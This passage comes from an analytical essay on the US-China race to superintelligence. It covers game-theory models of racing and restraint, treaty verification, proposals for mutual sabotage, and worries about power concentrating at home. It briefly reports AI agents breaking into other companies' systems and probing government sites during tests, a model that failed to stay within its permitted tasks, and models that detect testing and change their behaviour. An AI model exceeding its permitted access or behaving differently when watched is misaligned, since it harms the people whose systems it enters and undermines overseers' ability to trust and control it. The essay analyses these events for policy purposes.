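Roussel and colleagues also use "moratorium" to mean something milder than a ban. In their equations, one of the pausing states still ends up with a safe superintelligence, and the other may still be dominated by it. Mutual restraint in their model is therefore a slow and careful race, and the model has no option for the states to agree that nobody will build superintelligence. Such an agreement should appeal more than the modeled moratorium to a state that mainly wants to avoid domination, and less to one that badly wants the benefits of superintelligence.

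Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards restraint because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the international declaration on AI risks signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made cutting AI regulation a priority. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a third, Leonard Dung, co-wrote the two papers that deny a race is under way. None of this affects the algebra, but it is a reason to check the inputs they chose.

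*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, covers both kinds of game. Roussel and colleagues credit it with accounting for states' beliefs about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive, and for the returns on their investment before then. Neither Roussel and colleagues' own model nor Katzke and Futerman's payoffs include those returns, which matter because a country that stops developing better models gives up income now, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

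### What the games leave out

Katzke and Futerman, like Roussel and colleagues, treat a country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, and note that an American party fighting the next presidential election may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win it.

Companies are a bigger complication, because American and Chinese labs are pursuing superintelligence without a government project. A Chinese official checking whether the United States was holding back would look at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the Department of Energy. For either government, restraint would mean forbidding its own companies to develop their most valuable products.

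Each state also decides only once in both games. Real governments can watch each other for years and change course, which could make restraint easier because a state that cheats this year loses its rival's cooperation next year. But Roussel and colleagues expect that a state would pause only until getting ahead of its rival became worth more to it than further work on safety. They also suspect that restraint would be harder to sustain with more players, and that building more slowly and carefully might sometimes be better than either racing or pausing. Neither game lets a state sabotage its rival's project.

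### What inspectors could check

Verification can supply some of the missing trust. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is secretly racing, and then inspectors look for a project and find nothing. If inspectors catch half of all such projects, the officials should now be 67 per cent confident that China is holding back. If inspectors catch 90 per cent, confidence should rise to 91 per cent. To reach the 86 per cent needed when being dominated counts as −50, inspectors must catch about 85 per cent of secret projects. That standard is demanding but, as Katzke and Futerman say, well short of perfection.

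The speed of detection matters as much as the rate. If a cheating state needs a year to reach superintelligence and inspectors discover the project after one month, its rival has eleven months to respond. If they discover it after eleven months, the treaty has only given the cheating state a head start. An agreement therefore has to stop both sides far enough from superintelligence that a cheating state would be caught while its rival still had time to respond. This answers Aschenbrenner's objection in principle, but an agreement signed just before an intelligence explosion would be much weaker than one signed years earlier.

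Inspectors would begin with the data centres. Satellites can see both the buildings and the power lines that feed them. Katzke and Futerman point out that starting there gives away no new secrets, because a state's rivals can already photograph the buildings.

Chips are harder to track. Few factories can make the best ones, so inspectors could in theory count them as they leave the factory and later verify their owners' reports of where they are. But the United States knows more about the chips Nvidia sells to China than about those Huawei makes there, and Huawei's share is growing. A treaty would have to open Chinese factories to inspection, and Beijing would demand the same access in Taiwan or Arizona.

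None of these methods shows what the chips are doing, so Katzke and Futerman suggest outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers, and mechanisms built into the chips to monitor or restrict their use. They hope that several imperfect methods together will catch what each alone would miss. Rendall and colleagues add that AI itself could help monitor arms control agreements.

More intrusive inspections risk exposing secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals information that endangers the monitored state. An auditor who can confirm that a data centre is not training a superintelligence may also learn how its owner plans cyberattacks. Katzke and Futerman propose to keep military AI out of the buildings that inspectors enter. That would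 protect military secrets but not commercial ones such as the labs' algorithms, which American officials accuse China of trying to steal.

### Is a superintelligence project easy to recognise?

Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, because soldiers and office workers use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military form from its civilian form, and when the economy does not depend heavily on the technology. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project meets both conditions, because it would be far larger than most civilian AI projects and because no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet.

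This is true of superintelligence but much less true of the models that would lead to it. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a treaty should target projects to develop the most advanced general-purpose systems, which are the systems that OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek sell to the public. Eddie Wu's roadmap for Alibaba runs from AI that assists people to AI that improves itself, with no point at which a commercial product becomes a different kind of project. The same data centre can train a model and later serve it to customers.

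A treaty would therefore have to set a specific limit. It could limit the computing power used to train a model, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips and how long they run. It could limit what models can do, but tests of AI are imprecise, and Rendall and colleagues report that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Or it could forbid using AI to automate AI research, though programmers in every lab already use AI to write code.

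A limit on computing power is the easiest to inspect, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power a model needs by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Those 1,200 chips would fit in an ordinary office building, making them harder to detect than a cluster of 100,000. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that such progress would make control harder, as would methods for training one model across many sites.

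Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but it would then start to apply to universities and hospitals. They could also restrict research into better algorithms, which would be much harder for inspectors to monitor than buildings. A limit on chips would slow that research indirectly, because labs would have fewer chips for experiments.

A pause of a few years on the largest projects looks verifiable if both governments admit inspectors to their data centres and chip factories. A permanent ban looks much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller amounts of hardware. Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties apply most strongly to a permanent ban. A pause of a few years might still be worth having, since it would give researchers time to improve both AI control and inspection methods.

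### The calls to slow down

The best-known demand for restraint is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues report that its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it before then.

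James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and cited Wu's roadmap as evidence. His objection applies to a country that stops alone. Holding back while the rival races is a bad choice in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so the objection does not help decide which game the two countries are in.

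In 2026, public calls shifted from prohibition to a slower pace. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Amodei asked the industry to coordinate on slowing down in "We Must Pace the Frontier". In 2024 he had wanted democracies to build quickly. His change of emphasis carries some weight because his company profits from releasing better models. But a slowdown agreed among American labs would not by itself reassure anyone about Chinese labs.

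Trump has mostly refused to slow down. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", a remark that appears in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). (SI stands for Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI.)

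The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The announcement built on an agreement from September, when Xi visited Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

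On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control.

The incident channel still lacks most of what it needs to operate. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on which ones to pass on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in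 the other country would be a likely trigger. Chan gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent later described the agreement as a ban on autonomous AI in "major military actions". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

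The military agreement could prevent a terrible accident, but it would do little to ease the fear behind the racing argument. A state could keep a general in charge of every attack and still use superintelligence to design the weapons. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a general was making the decisions rather than approving a machine's. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep the agreement, and point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

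Bessent kept the agreement separate from the race. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This partly reversed the administration's earlier loosening, though Chinese companies could still buy the H200 with a licence. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit.

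As of late November, the two countries had announced no limits on the size of data centres, the power of models or the use of AI in research, so inspectors would have had nothing to verify. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. He argues that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder. He still sees the dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the dangers of advanced AI and build some confidence in each other.

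In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that came to see loss of control as worse would be more willing to pause. The incident channel could also build trust directly. Each alert would require a government to admit something embarrassing to its rival, which could often check the admission against its own intelligence. A few honest alerts would be modest evidence that a government keeps its word, though its rival's discovery of a hidden incident would be evidence against that.

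## Does a national project make the country that starts it safer?

As long as Washington and Beijing have no agreed limits on AI, either government may decide that its best protection is to build superintelligence first. The fourth premise of the racing argument is that trying to do so makes the rival's dominance less likely. That depends on how the rival responds when it learns of the project. It might speed up its own work, steal the results, or try to sabotage the project. A government that rushes might also lose control of the AI it builds.

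### The rival speeds up

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A country that buys tanks to defend its border could also use them to invade. Its neighbour cannot be sure which the country intends and buys tanks too, which leaves both poorer and no safer even though neither wanted a war.

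Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Fortresses, for example, cause little alarm because they cannot be moved across a border.

If the first premise is true, a race to superintelligence meets both conditions. Whoever has superintelligence first could overpower the rest, and a data centre that is training a model to protect power grids looks the same from outside as one that is training a model to shut them down. Katzke and Futerman add that advocates of an American project have given China and Russia plenty of reason to worry. In 2024, Amodei wrote of using military superiority to reach an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese strategists instead want a balance in which the great powers stay vulnerable to one another.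 They would probably see an American project as preparation for an attack, even if the United States only wanted to protect itself.

The first and fourth premises therefore pull against each other, because the more decisive superintelligence would be, the more reason China has to respond.

Suppose that without a national project, the United States would reach superintelligence in eight years and China in ten. An American project shortens the eight years to five. If China carries on as before, the American lead grows from two years to five. But if China responds with its own project and gets there in six years, the lead shrinks to one year, and researchers in both countries have less time to learn how to control what they are building. With these invented numbers, the American project reduces the American lead if it prompts China to speed up by more than three years.

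China might not be able to speed up that much in response, because it is short of chips and no government can end that shortage by decree in a year or two. Its companies are also already racing, and they would react to OpenAI's next model whether or not a government had paid for it. But a national project could add a good deal to the alarm that American companies cause anyway, because Beijing would learn from it that the American government itself now wants superintelligence. Beijing could respond by giving a single team the chips that several Chinese companies now share.

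### The rival steals

A rival can also respond by stealing the project's work. Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves the United States with a dilemma. If the project leaks, China can keep pace at a fraction of the cost. If it does not, China cannot keep pace and has a reason to attack before it is too late.

A single theft can wipe out a lead in models, but not a lead in the chips needed to run them. If China has a tenth as many advanced chips as the United States, it can run only a tenth as many copies of a stolen model to automate research, and the United States will pull ahead again. It will not pull far ahead if China also steals the next model and the one after that, and a project that lasts for years gives spies many chances.

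Keeping a foreign intelligence service out for that long would be extremely hard. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend that AI companies protect their models against terrorists and insiders, but consider protection against a superpower implausible. They say one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Removing them would send much of that talent abroad, and the government would then have to move everyone else to an isolated site. Katzke and Futerman expect such measures to put off some of the best researchers. They also point out that gathering the work in one place gives an attacker a single target.

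Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of the dilemma and doubt all of them. First, China might not recognize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but its power use, chip orders and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Third, China might have less reason to attack if it believed it could still win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

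The list leaves out the case in which China expects to lose the race but fears American retaliation more. Katzke and Futerman reply that Chinese leaders might think they could keep a small attack from growing into a large war. That is possible, but a sealed project would then invite attack only if the rival were willing to take that gamble, so the dilemma is less strict than it first appears. Most real projects would also leak some information but not all of it. Such a project might be the most dangerous kind, since the rival could learn how far behind it was without learning enough to catch up.

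### The rival sabotages the project

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they think China would act against it. Schmidt and Wang are hard to dismiss as doves, since both had warned about China before, but they also had investments or companies that a government monopoly might have pushed aside.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the US government using emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound that satellites could easily watch grow. China would have two reasons to stop the work. If the Americans kept control of their superintelligence, they could dictate terms to China, and if they lost control of it, everyone might die. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect such a project to typically end in extreme escalation.

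Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. An attacker could climb a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

| Step | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
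| Espionage | Read the project's messages and break into its staff's phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt the training data, make chips fail more often, bribe or blackmail an insider |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or shut down the cooling or the nearby power plant |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data centre or its power supply |
| Wider hostilities | Strike many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

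Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China can each already sabotage the other's AGI project, because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Even then, hackers and disloyal employees could sabotage it. If both governments understand this, neither will start a project that it expects the other to ruin.

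They think governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, to put large data centres far from cities, and to let inspectors check that a building is only serving ordinary customers. They would also discourage bunkers, because a state that is safe from retaliation is harder to deter. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for the same reason. They want the standoff to last only until the two sides have agreed how to go further safely.

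Much of the criticism concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that states cannot count on the threat of sabotage to deter rivals. A nuclear exchange destroys cities for good, whereas engineers can usually restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. One successful attack a year that delayed the project by three months would slow it by only a quarter. A government that expected to gain lasting dominance would probably accept that delay. *Against racing to AGI* similarly concludes that deterrence might slow AI down but would not stop it permanently.

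David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to prevent disaster from advanced AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A threat works best when both sides can tell what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter "destabilizing" projects, but a would-be attacker would find these as hard to recognise as a treaty inspector would. A rival may therefore attack a harmless business if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for proof.

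*Against racing to AGI* warns that making AI projects very hard to hack could increase the danger, because a rival that still wanted to stop one would have only missile strikes as an option. Covert sabotage also carries a risk that the MAIM proposal does not discuss. An attacker who corrupts training data to weaken a model might instead produce an equally capable one that behaves in ways its owners do not expect.

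### When would a state risk an attack?

A preventive attack is a strike meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, citing *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Rendall and colleagues also think that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and that an attacker might fail to destroy the programme.

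Bombing an American project's data centres would make sense to Chinese leaders only if they believed the project threatened them, expected the damage to last and thought they could contain the war. Suppose, for illustration, that they see a 30 per cent chance of the project ending in their subjection. Bombing would cut this to 15 per cent but carry a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, which they consider just as bad. The attack would lower the total danger from 30 to about 24 per cent. If the Americans could rebuild quickly and bombing cut the chance of subjection only to 25 per cent, the attack would raise the total danger to about 33 per cent.

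Rivals are unlikely to believe at the same time that a project is dangerous and that bombing would set it back. Early in a project, bombs could delay it by years, but its rivals have little proof that it is dangerous. Later they have the proof, but by then the project may have copied its models to dozens of places. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

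Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack on an AI project. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power, and they think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. They add that an AI race could make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

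A government that starts a national project should therefore expect spying and covert sabotage, which are cheap and easy to deny. Training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason, so the government might not know that anyone had attacked it. An air strike is much less likely, but the risk is highest when the project seems about to succeed.

### How hostility leads to haste

Even a project that nobody steals from or attacks can end badly if its leaders take too many risks. The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

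The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of building a safe AI, worth 1 to that team, and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, worth 0 to everybody.

*Enmity* measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own. At 0.5, it values the rival's half as much, and at 1, it considers the rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

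Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to lower its own safety level to just below 0.3, which would give it about a 30 per cent chance of success, worth about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60 per cent chance of a safe AI that the follower values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. The follower gains nothing by overtaking, but it would if the leader chose a safety level above 0.6.

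If enmity rises to 1, the leader's success is worth nothing to the follower. The follower is now willing to drop to a safety level just below 0.3 to win, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.3, where the follower could not overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. The chance of disaster has risen from 40 to 70 per cent, although neither team's ability has changed.

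In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This gives the following chances of disaster:

| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

A national project could affect both the lead and enmity. If it raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 70 per cent. Theft also makes the leader less careful. If spies cut its lead from 0.3 to 0.1 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would double from 40 to 80 per cent.

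The model's most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions. According to the formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing, 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions, and so does a leader that can see its rival close behind. At lower enmity, disaster can be less likely when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own.

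This result complicates the case for inspections. Two governments that want to hold back each need to know what the other is doing, but if they race anyway, that knowledge could make both more reckless, at least when each would hate to see the other win.

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple, and its percentages are not forecasts. Real teams can get better at building AI during the race and can change their minds about safety more than once. Some precautions may also help a team to win, because customers and generals want AI that does what it is told. The model also stops at an enmity of 1, which excludes people who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, although such people exist. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control. Arthur Compton,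 a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view when his colleagues wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes observations from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people act out a race to superintelligence. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, every team takes up to two political actions of its own invention and divides its research effort between projects, openly or in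 secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

Theft of rivals' models or algorithms was among the most common events in the games, and it often surprised a leading team near the end. In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A few games ended in nuclear war or at least the use of nuclear weapons. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or work together, at least one usually cheated.

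In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to release its most advanced AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, and had often talked about safety throughout the game. Some groups did agree to stop earlier, before anyone had built AGI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that those games often turned out better.

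Katzke and Futerman use the games as evidence that the loser of a race may attack, but this evidence is suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games included an attack, and the example they give is a cyber operation, not a bombing. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper. They also swapped notes over the years, so their opinions are not independent. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

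The players were a narrow group as well. Most games were played in Britain, in the United States or online, and players usually came through word of mouth among people interested in AI. Many were much less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, so the games are better evidence of how Western AI specialists expect Beijing to behave than of how it would. Players also face no real consequences for ordering an attack. The game's design may partly explain why teams refused to wait, since the session is nearly over by then and a team that waits may never get another turn.

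Some of the games provide evidence in favor of government involvement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams coordinated best when governments took control of their AI companies, especially if the governments had also made an agreement with each other. A government that controls its labs can make them follow an agreement or use them to race, depending on its goals.

### Can a lead buy safety?

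Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control is a reason to race, because a country with "a healthy lead" can "cash in" part of that lead to make its AI safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader takes every precaution when it is 0.6 ahead but very few when it is 0.1 ahead.

A lead that makes a country feel safe enough to slow down also frightens its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's dilemma, a rival is least likely to attack when it thinks it can still win the race, but then the leader has no months to spare for slowing down. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China is far behind, knows it, and neither steals the American model nor tries to stop the project. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that he seems to expect the United States to reach superintelligence without a preventive war.

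Critics also doubt that Washington would use its lead to make AI safer. The Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. To pause development for six months, a government would have to believe that its own AI was more dangerous than the threat from abroad, after telling the public the opposite for years.

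In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy follows Aschenbrenner's reasoning that only a leader is in a position to pause. It also gives some support to his critics' fear that a company with rivals close behind will not stop.

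Both Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

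OpenAI went further in September, after more of its agents got around their restrictions. It paused training and other work with its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the same week that OpenAI announced the pause.

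These pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without a large lead, which weakens the case for racing to gain time for a pause. But the pauses are poor evidence that anyone would stop for longer, since the known ones were partial or followed visible failures. An intelligence explosion might require developers to pause for many months, starting before anything had gone wrong.

The companies also had less to fear from each other than governments do. If OpenAI pauses and Anthropic gets ahead, OpenAI loses customers and perhaps some of its best researchers, but its staff do not expect Anthropic to conquer them. In the model's terms, enmity between the two companies is well below 1. Enmity between Washington and Beijing is probably much higher, and a government that wants money for a national project has a strong incentive to raise it.

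## Does fear of a foreign enemy concentrate power at home?

A government that wants money for a race has reason to make its rival look dangerous, and a frightened public may let its leaders do things it would otherwise forbid. The fifth premise of the racing argument is that the state's own lead would not endanger freedom. That depends partly on what leaders could do with superintelligence, and partly on whether courts, legislatures and newspapers could stop them. Fear of China could weaken these institutions long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

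### The garrison state

The best-known name for this worry is the "garrison state". The political scientist Harold Lasswell first discussed the idea in a 1937 article on the crisis between Japan and China, and developed it in *The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941), before the United States entered the Second World War. He imagined a world in which "the specialists on violence are the most powerful group in society". He meant soldiers, and contrasted them with businessmen, whom he called specialists on bargaining.

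His argument starts with the bomber, which could reach any city and so exposed civilians to the dangers of war along with the troops. If every factory matters to the war effort and every household is a target, the people who direct the fighting have a reason to direct jobs, production and the news as well. Officers therefore learn to manage factories and public opinion.

Power also moves up to a supreme leader and his council, who make the laws and suppress rival parties. Officials still praise democracy, but plebiscites replace elections, so people can only show that they agree. If an assembly survives at all, it meets briefly each year to ratify the leader's decisions.

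Rulers of a garrison state also need the danger to continue. Lasswell expected them to use war scares to persuade people to live with fewer consumer goods. He thought the scares would eventually stop working if no war followed, and that the rulers would then want some real bloodshed.

Lasswell called a garrison state probable, not inevitable, and admitted that no country had yet combined a military state with modern technology. He distinguished it from wartime emergencies, in which armies gain great authority for a few years and then lose it. A garrison state needs a lasting threat. Competition with China over AI could be one, because it has no obvious end and the leader always has to worry about its rival's next model. But company executives, whom Lasswell classed as specialists on bargaining, have the most direct power over AI today.

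### What happens in threatened countries

Lasswell had no data, but *Outside-In* (Gibler, 2010) proposed and tested a two-step mechanism. When a foreign state poses a serious threat, opposition politicians have a strong incentive to support the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto players, the people or institutions whose consent is needed to change policy. A president who needs two chambers to agree faces more veto players than one who rules by decree, so Gibler treats a fall in their number as centralisation.

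A leader's gain in power can last longer than the public support that a crisis brings. Support may fade within months, but a legislative chamber that lost its veto during that time may not get it back.

Gibler's results concern threats to a state's home territory, which he concludes have different domestic effects from other international conflicts. In *Final thoughts*, the last chapter of his later book on the subject, Gibler (2012) reports that people also become less tolerant of minorities when another state threatens their country's territory.

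In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler asked whether such threats can end democracy. They estimated the threat that each democracy with a land neighbour faced between 1946 and 2016, including threats that had not led to an open dispute. Democracies under high threat failed more often, even after the researchers accounted for other common causes of failure. Part of their explanation is that a state that fears invasion by land keeps a large army, which makes its leader more powerful at home.

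This tendency has exceptions. India has had territorial disputes with Pakistan and China for most of its history and has kept holding competitive elections, while Pakistan's army has repeatedly taken power. The findings also apply poorly to the United States, which is much less like the threatened countries than Taiwan is. An ocean separates the United States from China, and China claims no US territory.

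People who accept the racing argument, however, believe that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower all others, so they see a threat to their own homeland. If most American voters came to believe this, the rivalry with China might have the domestic effects that Gibler found in territorial disputes.

### Do Americans rally against China?

Gibler's first step, in which the opposition supports the leader, looks doubtful in the United States today. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) tested it partly by measuring how much Republicans and Democrats in Congress differed when they spoke about countries that had caused security crises. Their speeches had sometimes been less partisan during past crises, but many recent crises came with greater division. The paper also compared how the two parties' supporters rated the president. The gap between their ratings narrowed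 in a crisis and soon widened again.

The third test was an experiment in which 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about the threat from China. The reports did not make participants think better of the other party. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together in their attitudes to China when the warning came from non-partisan experts, but further apart when a message from party politicians accompanied the same information.

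In survey experiments, Schwartz and Tierney (2025, *Us And Them*) found that a vivid description of a foreign threat reduced polarisation among Americans only when they also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat. The downside of this unity was that the public also became more willing to break norms about the use of force against China.

A president therefore cannot silence the opposition simply by mentioning China. But China is one of the few subjects on which leaders of the two parties often agree, and a bipartisan commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The experiments are also weak evidence of how Americans would react if China seemed about to build superintelligence, because reading a short text is very different from living through a crisis.

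### Why the Cold War did not produce a garrison state

The Cold War is the best American test of Lasswell's idea, since the Soviet threat lasted four decades and put every American city at risk. Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines why the United States built enormous military power without its government becoming much more powerful.

European kings needed taxes, conscripts and supplies for their wars, and built strong states to get them. The United States had few dangerous neighbours and faced the same pressure only after the Second World War. Friedberg studied five things that the US government had to do between 1945 and about 1961: raise money, raise troops, produce weapons, pay for military research and support the industries on which defence depended. For each, he looked at plans that had a real chance of adoption. The main alternatives to what the government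 chose would all have required more from society and made the state more intrusive.

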